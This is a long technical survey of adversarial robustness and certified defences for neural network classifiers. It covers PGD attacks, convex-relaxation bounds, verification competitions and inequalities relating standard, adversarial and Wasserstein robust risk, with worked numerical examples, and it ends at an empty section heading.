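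In practice the two losses led to similar results. Mądry and colleagues had already tried a margin-based attack in 2017, and their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate under it, compared with 45.8% under the cross-entropy attack. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a conventionally trained network was 45.91% accurate against 40 rounds of PGD and 43.64% accurate against ten rounds of their own attack, so PGD overstated its accuracy by at least two points. On nine leading networks, their attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack with far less computation, but so did an existing attack that also targets wrong classes one at a time.

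The new method's clearest benefit appeared late in training. Conventional adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. Against 40 rounds of PGD, the conventionally trained network fell from 45.91% at its best point to 39.45% at the end of training, while the network trained with the new method fell from 45.22% to 45.00%. Stopping conventional training at its best point therefore gives slightly higher accuracy than the new method, and requires one search per image instead of nine. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate, but they tested training on only one dataset and one type of network.

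Theorists disagree about the defender's surrogate loss too. In ordinary classification, minimising a suitable convex surrogate also minimises the error rate. Robey and colleagues report that two groups, in 2020 and 2022, claimed that no convex surrogate does the same for adversarial error with linear models, and that Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues challenged this claim in 2021. Robey and colleagues leave the same analysis of their own method to future work.

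## Proven bounds on adversarial loss from convex duality

A certified bound must never be below the worst loss that an attacker could cause. Researchers in robust optimisation had long obtained such bounds from duality, as Bertsimas and Sim did for their budget constraint. Wong and Kolter applied this method to deep networks in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017). They describe their work as the next step in connecting adversarial examples with robust optimisation, after the linear models of Xu and colleagues and the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues.

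Wong and Kolter's networks alternate linear layers with the ReLU, $z=\max(0,\hat z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a given image and wrong class, the margin here is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score, the reverse of Robey and colleagues' margin. The image is safe if the margin for every wrong class stays positive under attack. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, because the set of scores that an attacker can reach is not convex. Wong and Kolter therefore enclose this set in a larger convex one and minimise the margin over that. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, the image is provably safe.

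### One ReLU as a triangle

Suppose the input $\hat z$ of a ReLU is known to lie between −1 and 2. The possible pairs $(\hat z,z)$ form a bent line from $(-1,0)$ through $(0,0)$ to $(2,2)$. The smallest convex set that contains this line, its convex hull, is the triangle with those three corners:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\tfrac23(\hat z+1).$$

At $\hat z=0$ the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 2/3. For general limits $\ell<0<u$, the upper edge is $z\le u(\hat z-\ell)/(u-\ell)$. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and the relaxation is exact.

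Replacing every undecided ReLU (one whose input may have either sign) with a triangle turns minimising the margin into a linear programme. For a single ReLU this introduces no error, since a linear function reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner, and all three corners are points on the ReLU's graph. Errors appear when several ReLUs depend on the same input. Suppose two ReLUs both receive $x$, which lies between −1 and 2, and the margin is $1.5+z_1-z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their outputs. The outputs are always equal, so the true margin is 1.5 everywhere. But the linear programme can put $z_1$ at the bottom of its triangle and $z_2$ at the top of its own, which at $x=0$ gives a margin of 0.83. This bound is still positive, so it certifies the network. If the true margin were 0.5 everywhere, the network would be just as immune to attack, but the bound would be −0.17 and would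 prove nothing.

### A bound from one backward pass

A solver could handle this linear programme, but the programme has variables for every neuron, and training would require solving it for every image and every wrong class at every step. Wong and Kolter use the dual programme instead. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so they can use a good one without finding the optimum.

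In the example, solving the dual amounts to choosing a straight line for each ReLU. The output $z_2$ lowers the margin, so its line is the upper edge of the triangle. The output $z_1$ raises the margin, so its line must lie below the ReLU, and any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 does. Therefore

$$1.5+z_1-z_2\ \ge\ 1.5+\alpha x-\tfrac23(x+1).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, so its minimum is at −1 or 2. This minimum is −0.5 for $\alpha=0$, 0.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.83 for $\alpha=2/3$, the last of which matches the optimum of the linear programme. All three bounds are valid, though the first is too weak to certify anything. Wong and Kolter set $\alpha=u/(u-\ell)$ for every undecided ReLU, which is the best choice here but not always.

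In a deep network the same substitution works backwards from the output. It starts with the coefficients of the margin on the last layer. A ReLU that is always on leaves its coefficient unchanged, one that is always off sets it to zero, and an undecided one multiplies it by $u/(u-\ell)$ and adds a constant if the upper edge is in use. Multiplying by the layer's weights then carries the coefficients back to the layer before. This is almost the computation that gives a network's gradients. The result is a linear function $a^\top x'+\beta$ that lies below the margin for every permitted input $x'$, so

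$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\text{margin}(x')\ \ge\ a^\top x+\beta-\varepsilon\|a\|_*.$$

The last term is the dual-norm penalty from linear models, with $a$ in place of the weights.

The method first requires lower and upper limits, $\ell$ and $u$, on the input to every ReLU. In the first layer, these follow directly from the dual norm. For each later layer, Wong and Kolter treat the ReLU inputs as the outputs of a shorter network and apply the same bound to them. Most of the computation goes into this step.

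The training method computes a lower bound on the margin for each wrong class, then obtains an upper bound on the worst-case loss by evaluating the cross-entropy as though all these margins occurred together. This upper bound is somewhat pessimistic, because the attacker may need a different input for each wrong class. Since no inner maximisation remains, gradient descent can reduce the upper bound directly, without Danskin's theorem. The problem is still not convex in the weights, so training may produce a poor network, but the bound is valid for any network it produces.

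The same calculation works on images whose label is unknown, using the predicted class in place of the true class. If the bound is positive, no permitted change can alter the prediction, although the prediction may already be wrong. A system that flags every image without a positive bound will catch all adversarial examples within the budget, along with some harmless images.

### What the guarantee cost

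Wong and Kolter tested the method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and on motion-sensor data for recognising human activities. The budget limits how much each input feature can change.

| Data and budget | Error with standard training | Error with certified training | Error under PGD attack, certified training | Proven upper bound, certified training |
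|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity, 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST, the certified network's true error against the worst permitted attack lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. For the networks with standard training, the upper bound on error was 100% on all three image datasets, so it certified no images. The guarantee is useful only for networks trained to have it, and that training increases their error on unperturbed images, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST.

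Training was also slow. The MNIST network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, yet took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Computing the limits on the ReLUs requires roughly one extra pass for each input dimension, which Wong and Kolter call completely infeasible for ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs. At the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang developed a different bound from a semidefinite programme. It avoided the layer-by-layer limits but applied only to two-layer networks, and it guaranteed an error of at most 35% on MNIST.

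### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

Other researchers soon proposed faster or tighter ways to choose the lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for ReLU networks, neither these methods nor any other that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its own input $\hat z$ can give a tighter bound than the linear programme with a triangle for every neuron. The dual can't give a tighter bound either, because its best value is the same.

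They then measured the ceiling by solving the linear programmes to optimality, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran a mixed-integer solver for up to an hour on each problem. This solver treats each undecided ReLU as either on or off and gives the exact answer if it finishes. The figures below are error rates on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

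| Training | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter) | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The adversarially trained network has a true worst-case error of at most 34.37%, but no method subject to the barrier can prove an upper bound below 61.59%. Solving the linear programme to optimality closes only a small part of the gap. For the certified network, the triangle relaxation is nearly tight, and the exact solver finished within the time limit.

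The second row suggests that the barrier matters more for checking existing networks than for training new ones, because training can produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. Salman and colleagues also make this point, citing 2018 work by Sven Gowal and colleagues, who trained on interval bounds. These bounds are often even looser than the triangles, but the trained networks still reached the best verified accuracy of the time.

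A group at Google and several universities found a way past the barrier with methods from integer programming. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the numbers that enter its weighted sum. Suppose that $\hat z=x_1+2x_2-1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1. The sum again ranges from −1 to 2, so the triangle allows $z$ to be 2/3 at the point $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, where the true value is 0. The convex hull over both inputs instead has the upper limits

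$$z\le 2x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad z\le x_1+x_2,$$

and the first of these forces $z$ to be 0 there. The triangle's excess can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

The number of such inequalities a neuron needs can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore add them only when needed, as integer-programming solvers do with cutting planes. They prove that finding a violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast backward-pass version of the method certified more images than the best possible triangle bound.

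### Two bounds from robust optimisers

*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) has four authors, three of whom work in operations research, including Dimitris Bertsimas, known for the budget of uncertainty, and Dick den Hertog. The paper criticises earlier work on neural networks for adopting the formulation of robust optimisation without its more advanced tools. Those tools need a function that is convex or concave in the uncertain data, and a network is neither. Many of them also add variables and constraints for every data point, which would make ordinary training software unusable. The paper offers two ways round these problems.

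The first, called aRUB, replaces the margin $m$ for each wrong class with its linear approximation at the image. The smallest value of this approximation over all changes of size at most $\rho$ is

$$m(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_*,$$

and training feeds these values into the cross-entropy. Shaham and colleagues had used a linear approximation of the loss to find altered images to train on. Here the approximation becomes part of the loss itself, and it covers only the network's scores, which are exactly linear in a small enough region around most images. But aRUB guarantees nothing, because the network may bend within the permitted distance. In tests during training on tabular data, its value was at least as high as the loss that a PGD attack reached in 99% of cases for small per-feature budgets, but in only 79% for a budget of 1. PGD may itself miss the worst input, so even 99% is flattering.

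The second method, RUB, gives a proven bound when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features, known as the L1 norm. The bound is not exact, only safe. For a two-layer network the margin has the form $b+\sum_j c_j\max(0,h_j(\delta))$, where $h_j(\delta)$ is the input of neuron $j$ after a change $\delta$. Since $\max(0,h)\ge t\,h$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$m(x+\delta)\ \ge\ b+\sum_{c_j>0}c_j\,t_j\,h_j(\delta)-\sum_{c_j<0}|c_j|\max\big(0,h_j(\delta)\big).$$

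The right-hand side is concave in $\delta$, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the permitted region. Each corner of an L1 ball changes one feature by the entire budget, up or down, so $M$ features give only $2M$ corners to check, compared with $2^M$ if each feature had its own limit. Bertsimas and colleagues derive the bound from convex conjugates, a standard tool of robust optimisation, and extend it to deeper networks by repeating the split at each layer.

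They say that the method doesn't rely on convex relaxations. In a two-layer network, though, the line $t_jh_j$ is the same kind of line as $\alpha x$ in Wong and Kolter's dual. RUB keeps the ReLUs with negative coefficients exact, where Wong and Kolter use the upper edge of the triangle. With the same slopes, RUB would never be looser than the dual, but its rule for choosing slopes is cruder, setting $t_j$ to 1 if the neuron is on at the original image and 0 otherwise. If the original input in the two-ReLU example is 0.5, midway between the limits, this rule gives a proven margin of 0.5, compared with 0.83 from the dual.

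### Testing the two bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks on 46 tabular datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR. The main comparison used networks with three hidden layers of 200 neurons. They compared their methods with ordinary training, PGD training and a penalty from linearising the whole loss. On images, they also tested one-step adversarial training and Wong and Kolter's method. Against small attacks on the tabular data, aRUB and PGD training ranked best. On Fashion-MNIST with a per-pixel budget of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 80.43% for PGD training, 79.80% for aRUB, 67.15% for Wong and Kolter's method and 65.08% for RUB.

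RUB did best against large attacks, but this evidence is weak. Its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was still 37.77% with a per-pixel budget of 5, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other. The attacks must have been poor, as with the 70% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues questioned.

The certified results don't have this problem because they are proofs. The table shows the share of Fashion-MNIST test images that RUB's bound certifies as correctly classified under every attack within an L1 budget.

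| Training | Budget 0 | Budget 2.8 | Budget 14 | Budget 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUB | 90.27% | 86.02% | 76.21% | 66.95% |
| aRUB (L1 version) | 90.51% | 85.59% | 69.61% | 47.54% |
| PGD | 89.92% | 78.75% | 19.22% | 15.55% |
| Ordinary | 88.59% | 77.50% | 15.04% | 9.88% |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 2.8 can turn two pixels from black to white. RUB certified 97.11% of MNIST images at that budget and 45.66% of CIFAR images at a budget of 5.54. RUB has an advantage in these tests because it is the only method trained on the bound used for certification. Under actual L1 attacks on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 28, PGD training scored 73.16% and RUB 75.70%, so most of the gap in the last column probably comes from a loose bound on the PGD networks. The certified comparison also leaves out Wong and Kolter's method, the obvious competitor.

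Robust training raised standard accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in this study, from 88.59% to as much as 90.51%, whereas Wong and Kolter found that it greatly reduced standard accuracy. The two results are compatible because the studies set the training budget differently. Bertsimas and colleagues chose it separately for each column of the table, so the networks in the first column could use a very small budget, which acts as ordinary regularisation. Wong and Kolter held the budget at the level they wanted to certify.

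Checking every corner takes a lot of memory, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 features and so 6,144 corners to check. On the image datasets, RUB processed 4.8 batches a second, slightly more than PGD training (3.7) and far fewer than aRUB (over 50). Bertsimas and colleagues explain how to apply RUB to convolutional networks but did not test it on them because of the memory it needs.

### Certification in 2026

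An annual competition compares programs that try to prove properties of trained networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 programs and 30 sets. A typical problem is to determine whether any change within a given limit can alter the classification of one image. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

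The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the same kind of backward pass as Wong and Kolter's method. It improves the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent instead of fixing them, and combines the bounds with branch and bound, a standard method of integer programming. It picks an undecided ReLU and treats the cases $\hat z\le0$ and $\hat z\ge0$ separately, since the ReLU is linear in each. In the two-ReLU example, one split proves the true margin of 1.5, but in general the number of cases can double with every split. The program also uses cutting planes, and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines similar techniques, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A deliberately simple entry that ran only a PGD attack and a backward-pass bound came ninth.

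Programs are now tested on much larger networks than those of 2017. One set has 200 problems on a network with 3.6 million parameters that classifies small versions of ImageNet pictures, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. It appears in only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and the programs can't necessarily solve them. Certifying the adversarial risk over a test set of 10,000 images would require a separate proof for each image. Certified training has its own set of 60 problems on six networks. The sixth-placed program, CORA, can train robust networks as well as check them.

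Rounding also limits what such a proof means. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so the two can give different results for an input very close to the boundary between classes. For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules so that a counterexample can refute another program's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance when they run the network on a fixed reference system. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline inputs may still depend on numerical details of that system.

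None of the 13 program descriptions mentions aRUB or RUB. One likely reason is that aRUB is not a proven bound, while RUB covers only L1 budgets and the competition's permitted inputs are usually a box, with separate limits for each feature. Six descriptions list Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programmes, as a required or optional component. The optimisation methods routinely used in certification therefore come mostly from linear and integer programming, and the bounds that robust-optimisation researchers designed for neural networks have had no visible influence on these programs.

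## Inequalities that connect the three risks

The verification methods described above need a new computation for every image. A cheaper bound on the adversarial risk needs only two numbers for the whole model, its standard risk and the Lipschitz constant of its loss. The robust risk lies between the adversarial risk and this bound, so a single chain of inequalities connects all three risks:

$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(\theta;r)\ \le\ R_{\text{rob}}(\theta;r)\ \le\ R_{\text{std}}(\theta)+r\,\operatorname{Lip}(\ell).$$

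The robust risk here is taken over the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the data distribution, and the attacker can move each point by at most the same $r$. The Lipschitz constant is taken with respect to the input only, because no opponent may change a label. We call the last expression the Lipschitz bound. A training method that keeps this bound small also keeps both the adversarial and robust risks small.

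### A proof of each step

The standard risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk because the attacker may leave every point where it is.

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) compares the adversarial and robust risks by treating the attack as a way of moving probability mass. The attack sends each input to the worst input within distance $r$, and $P'$ is the distribution of the results. The ordinary average loss on $P'$ is the adversarial risk on $P$. No mass moves farther than $r$, so the average distance is at most $r$, and $P'$ lies inside the Wasserstein ball. The robust risk is the largest average loss in that ball, so it is at least as large as the adversarial risk. If no worst input exists because the loss only approaches its supremum, the argument still works with inputs whose loss is arbitrarily close to it.

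The same argument works for a Wasserstein ball of any order. Cranko and colleagues proved the inequality in 2018 for any closed set of permitted changes, where $r$ is the size of the largest change in the set.

The last step holds because moving mass a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $t\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)$, so moving it an average distance of at most $r$ raises the expected loss by at most $r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)$.

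Each inequality can be strict. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and the hinge loss, *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that an attack raises the average loss by at most

$$r\,\|w\|_*\times(\text{share of points whose loss is positive under attack}).$$

The order-1 opponent raises the risk by the full $r\|w\|_*$. If 95% of the points are so far on the correct side that the attack leaves their loss at zero, the per-point attacker raises it by at most a twentieth of that amount. Minimising the robust risk is therefore a cautious way to prepare for a per-point attack, and most cautious when a good robust classifier exists.

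### Why order infinity gives the adversarial risk

In a ball of order infinity, the robust risk equals the adversarial risk. It is at least as large by the argument of Tu and colleagues. It is also no larger, because any distribution in the ball can be produced by a plan that moves no mass farther than $r$. The loss of each piece of mass is then at most the worst loss within $r$ of its starting point, so the average loss is at most the adversarial risk. Splitting a data point into pieces does not help this opponent, because every piece can move the same distance and so has the same best destination.

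The order-infinity distance is an infimum over plans, so it is not obvious that any plan has a longest trip of exactly $r$. The proof in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* takes a sequence of plans whose longest trips are at most $r+1/k$ and passes to a limit. It covers losses that are continuous or take only finitely many values, such as the error rate. According to Cranko and colleagues, Matthew Staib and Stefanie Jegelka had already stated an equality for order infinity in 2017. Cranko and colleagues leave it out of their table of earlier results because they consider the order-infinity ball a "much more exotic object", but that ball describes the attacker in most of adversarial machine learning.

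The most general version comes from Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. They compare four descriptions of the attacker that other papers use:

- the worst input within the budget, chosen separately at each point
- a fixed map that sends each input to another one nearby
- a random rule for moving inputs
- a choice of distribution from an order-infinity ball

In ordinary finite-dimensional space, the per-point attacker and the order-infinity opponent produce the same risk for any Lebesgue-measurable loss, which includes practically any function one would write down. All four descriptions agree if the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the higher value at any jump. Some fixed map then achieves the worst case exactly.

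Pydi and Jog report that neglecting these conditions has led to incorrect proofs. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when $x<0$, and a data point lies at 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the point only as far as 0, where the classifier is still right, so the attack fails. Some definitions instead count an attack as successful whenever the distance from the point to the region of errors is at most the budget. That distance is exactly 0.5, so under these definitions the attack succeeds. The two kinds of definition agree when the data have a probability density, because points at exactly the critical distance then have probability zero.

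### When the Lipschitz bound is exact

If the loss is convex in the input and the inputs can lie anywhere in space, the order-1 robust risk equals the Lipschitz bound, because a convex function never becomes less steep along a straight line uphill. For any $\delta>0$, there is a direction in which the slope comes within $\delta$ of the Lipschitz constant. The opponent moves a fraction $r/t$ of the mass a distance $t$ in that direction, so the average distance is $r$. As $t$ grows, the gain per unit of distance approaches at least $\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)-\delta$, wherever the mass started. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the opponent can raise the average loss by an amount as close to $r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)$ as it likes.

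Other groups had already proved special cases. Cranko and colleagues credit Soroosh Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues with the equality for linear classifiers whose loss is a convex, Lipschitz function of the margin. They credit a 2019 tutorial by Daniel Kuhn and others with the equality for all convex Lipschitz losses when the ball is centred on an empirical distribution. Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt had proved the upper bound in 2016 for similar losses, convex or not. Cranko and colleagues extend the equality to any data distribution and to infinite-dimensional spaces.

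Their ICML 2021 version also allows transport costs such as the squared distance, but this extension covers only constant losses. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\lambda d^2$ between any two points a distance $d$ apart. If we divide the path between them into $n$ equal steps, each step changes the loss by at most $\lambda(d/n)^2$, so the total change is at most $\lambda d^2/n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

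For nonconvex losses, Cranko and colleagues limit how far the robust risk can fall below the Lipschitz bound. They use the convex envelope $\bar\ell$, the largest convex function that never exceeds the loss. On a graph with one input, it has the shape of a string pulled tight from below. The robust risk of $\ell$ is at least that of $\bar\ell$, and the equality for convex functions gives the latter exactly:

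$$R_{\text{rob}}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\bar\ell\,]+r\operatorname{Lip}(\bar\ell)\ =\ R_{\text{std}}-\mathbb{E}[\ell-\bar\ell\,]+r\operatorname{Lip}(\bar\ell).$$

The robust risk is also at least the standard risk. Together these two facts give the theorem:

$$R_{\text{std}}+r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)-R_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)-\max\big\{0,\ r\operatorname{Lip}(\bar\ell)-\mathbb{E}[\ell-\bar\ell\,]\big\}.$$

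This is informative when the loss is nearly convex. For example, if we add gentle bumps of height 0.02 to the flat part of the hinge loss, the envelope is the original hinge loss, which is as steep as before, so the gap is at most 0.02.

For a loss that is bounded above, the theorem adds nothing to what already follows from the robust risk being at least the standard risk. A convex function defined on the whole space must be constant if it is bounded above, because if it rose in any direction it would keep rising and eventually exceed the bound. The envelope is therefore constant, its Lipschitz constant is zero, and the theorem's bound on the gap is $r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)$. Cranko and colleagues show that the bound on the gap cannot be improved in general, using a case in which all the data already lie where the loss is highest. The opponent then cannot raise the loss, so the gap equals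 $r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)$.

### The two-point example with a cap

In the two-point example from the start, the order-1 robust risk equals the Lipschitz bound because the hinge loss is convex. A cap on the loss separates all four quantities in the chain. Keep half the data at 0 and half at 3, with a budget of 0.5, but let the loss be

$$\ell(x)=\min\big(1.5,\ \max(0,\,1-x)\big).$$

The loss now stops rising once $x$ falls to −0.5. An attacker with a separate budget for each point cannot move the point at 0 below −0.5, so the adversarial risk is still 0.75. The standard risk is still 0.5, and the Lipschitz bound is still 1 because the steepest slope has not changed.

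The order-1 opponent also begins by moving the point 0 to −0.5. Half the mass moves half a unit, which uses an average distance of 0.25, half of the budget. Moving this mass any farther would be pointless because of the cap. The opponent therefore spends the other 0.25 on the mass at 3. Each unit of mass taken from 3 to −0.5 travels 3.5 and gains 1.5 in loss, so the opponent can afford to move 0.25/3.5, or one fourteenth, of the total mass. This adds 1.5/14, or about 0.107, to the average loss. The robust risk is

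$$0.75+\frac{1.5}{14}=\frac67\approx0.857.$$

| Quantity, with budget 0.5 and the loss capped at 1.5 | Value |
|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0.5 |
| Adversarial risk (robust risk of order infinity) | 0.75 |
| Robust risk of order 2 | about 0.765 |
| Robust risk of order 1 | about 0.857 |
| Lipschitz bound | 1 |

A dual formula due to Gao and Kleywegt confirms that no opponent can do better. In the form that Tu and colleagues use, the order-1 robust risk is

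$$R_{\text{rob}}=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\lambda\|z-z'\|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For any fixed $\lambda$, the expression in braces is an upper bound on the robust risk, and the best $\lambda$ makes the bound exact. In the example, we set $\lambda=3/7$, the increase in loss per unit of distance for mass that moves from 3 to −0.5. The penalty then cancels the increase, so the supremum at 3 is zero. At 0, the supremum is the capped loss minus the penalty for half a unit, or $1.5-3/14=9/7$. The whole expression is $3/14+9/14=6/7$, which matches the robust risk.

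The Lipschitz bound comes from the same formula. When the multiplier equals the Lipschitz constant, moving a point never raises the loss by more than the penalty for the move. The supremum at each point is therefore the original loss, and the formula gives the standard risk plus $r\operatorname{Lip}(\ell)$. The bound is loose in the example because the optimal multiplier is 3/7, less than half the Lipschitz constant.

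A limit on the inputs has the same effect as a cap on the loss. Suppose the loss is the ordinary hinge loss, which is convex, but no input can be lower than −0.5. The opponent has the same choices as before, and the robust risk is again 6/7. Images have such limits because every pixel value must lie between black and white. The proof for convex losses requires an opponent who can move inputs arbitrarily far, so even a convex loss may have a robust risk below the Lipschitz bound for images.

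### An opponent who cannot split a point

The opponent described earlier, who chooses a radius $g(z)$ for each data point, has the flexible budget of the order-1 ball but must move all the mass at a point together. Cranko and colleagues proved that this opponent can match the order-1 robust risk when no single point has positive probability, so that there is no mass to split. Their theorem also requires a continuous loss and compact support.

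In the capped example, this opponent achieves only 0.75. The radii at 0 and 3 can sum to at most 1. Moving the point at 3 has no effect until it passes 1, two units away, so the best choice is to move the point at 0 to −0.5 and leave the other alone. The order-1 opponent reaches 6/7 by splitting off one seventh of the mass at 3.

The example shows why the theorem excludes point masses. If the mass at each point is instead spread evenly over an interval of width 0.02, the opponent can give a radius of about 3.5 to one seventh of the interval around 3 and a radius of zero to the rest. No point's mass has to be split between different radii, and the average loss is about 6/7.

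An empirical distribution consists entirely of lumps, so the equality doesn't cover a finite training set. Cranko and colleagues claimed otherwise in 2020. They wrote that earlier results all concerned empirical distributions, that any finite set is compact, and that "these empirical distributions satisfy the concentration assumption". The support is compact, but the assumption also excludes lumps. The capped loss is continuous and the two data points form a compact set, yet the two sides of the equality are 0.75 and 0.857. The remark also appears in the published version of 2021, although a table on an earlier page correctly lists the absence of lumps as a condition. The error doesn't affect the theorem, and its inequality holds for empirical distributions.

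The slip affects the claim that the theorem includes the earlier results, because Gao and Kleywegt's equality for concave losses and empirical distributions does not follow from a theorem about distributions without lumps. Their equality holds for much the same reason as Stefansson and colleagues' regression result. When the loss is concave, moving a whole point to the average destination of its pieces gives an average loss at least as high as splitting it.

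An earlier claim about linear classifiers needs a similar correction. In 2018, Cranko and colleagues credited Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues with proving that adversarial and robust risk are equal for linear classifiers with any Lipschitz loss of the margin. The uncapped two-point example has this form, but its two risks differ, at 0.75 and 1. The 2021 paper lists the equality only under an "additional strong regularity condition".

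If the loss is bounded, an opponent who cannot split points does almost as well on a large training set as one who can. With $n$ distinct samples of equal weight, the order-1 opponent solves a linear programme in which the distance budget is the only constraint that the samples share. Such a programme has an optimal solution, or one arbitrarily close to optimal, that splits at most one sample. Moving that whole sample to the nearer of its two destinations keeps the opponent within the budget and, if the loss lies between 0 and $M$, lowers the average loss by at most $M/n$. In the example this bound is 0.75, and the actual shortfall is about 0.107. With 60,000 training images and the same $M$, the bound would be 1/40,000.

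For a bounded loss and a large sample, the order-1 opponent is almost the same as an attacker who can share one budget among all the data points. The important difference from ordinary adversarial training is this sharing, which matters however large the sample is.

### A test on random classifiers

Cranko and colleagues checked how much the whole chain gives away on 100 random kernel classifiers. A kernel classifier scores an image by its similarity to a set of reference images. Here there were 100 reference images from MNIST, with random weights between −2 and 2, and the similarity was Gaussian:

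$$k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Cranko and colleagues set the width $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of images. For each classifier, they ran a PGD attack and plotted the resulting adversarial risk against the Lipschitz bound. The attacker could make a change of length up to 3 in one test and change each pixel by up to 0.3 in the other. The points lay close to the diagonal, and they conclude that the bounds are "tight in practice".

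The test does not fully support this conclusion, because both coordinates of each dot come from a local search. PGD may underestimate the adversarial risk, which would make the true gap smaller, and the search for the steepest slope may underestimate the Lipschitz bound, which would make the true gap larger.

The choice of classifiers matters more. These functions are untrained, and they are smooth because their width is as large as the typical distance between images. Training lowers the loss at the data points, often to nearly zero, and a good classifier stays flat there while changing quickly somewhere between the classes. The attacker then gains little at most points, but the Lipschitz constant still depends on the steepest slope anywhere. A test on trained networks would have been more informative about the cases people care about.

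In the same paper, Cranko and colleagues do train kernel classifiers with a limit on their Lipschitz constant. A simple method measures the slope at random inputs and penalises it where it is too large, but the number of inputs needed may grow exponentially with the dimension. Cranko and colleagues avoid this for Gaussian kernels, which are products of one-dimensional functions. To approximate an upper bound on the slope with an error of $\epsilon$, they use a number of samples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and only logarithmically with the dimension. The limit is a convex constraint, so a solver can still find the best classifier.

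They compared the resulting classifiers with Parseval networks, which limit the Lipschitz constant by making each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal. Under PGD attacks, the Gaussian kernel classifier was more accurate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, the classifiers received 512 features from a separately trained network, and the attacker altered those features directly, which is a different problem from altering the photographs.

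The chain of inequalities guaranteed very little in these experiments. The limit on the Lipschitz constant was 100 for changes of limited length and 1,000 for per-pixel changes. At a per-pixel budget of 0.3, a classifier at this limit has a Lipschitz bound of at least 300, while a misclassified image can have a hinge loss as low as 1. The evidence that these classifiers are robust therefore comes from the attacks that failed.

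### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

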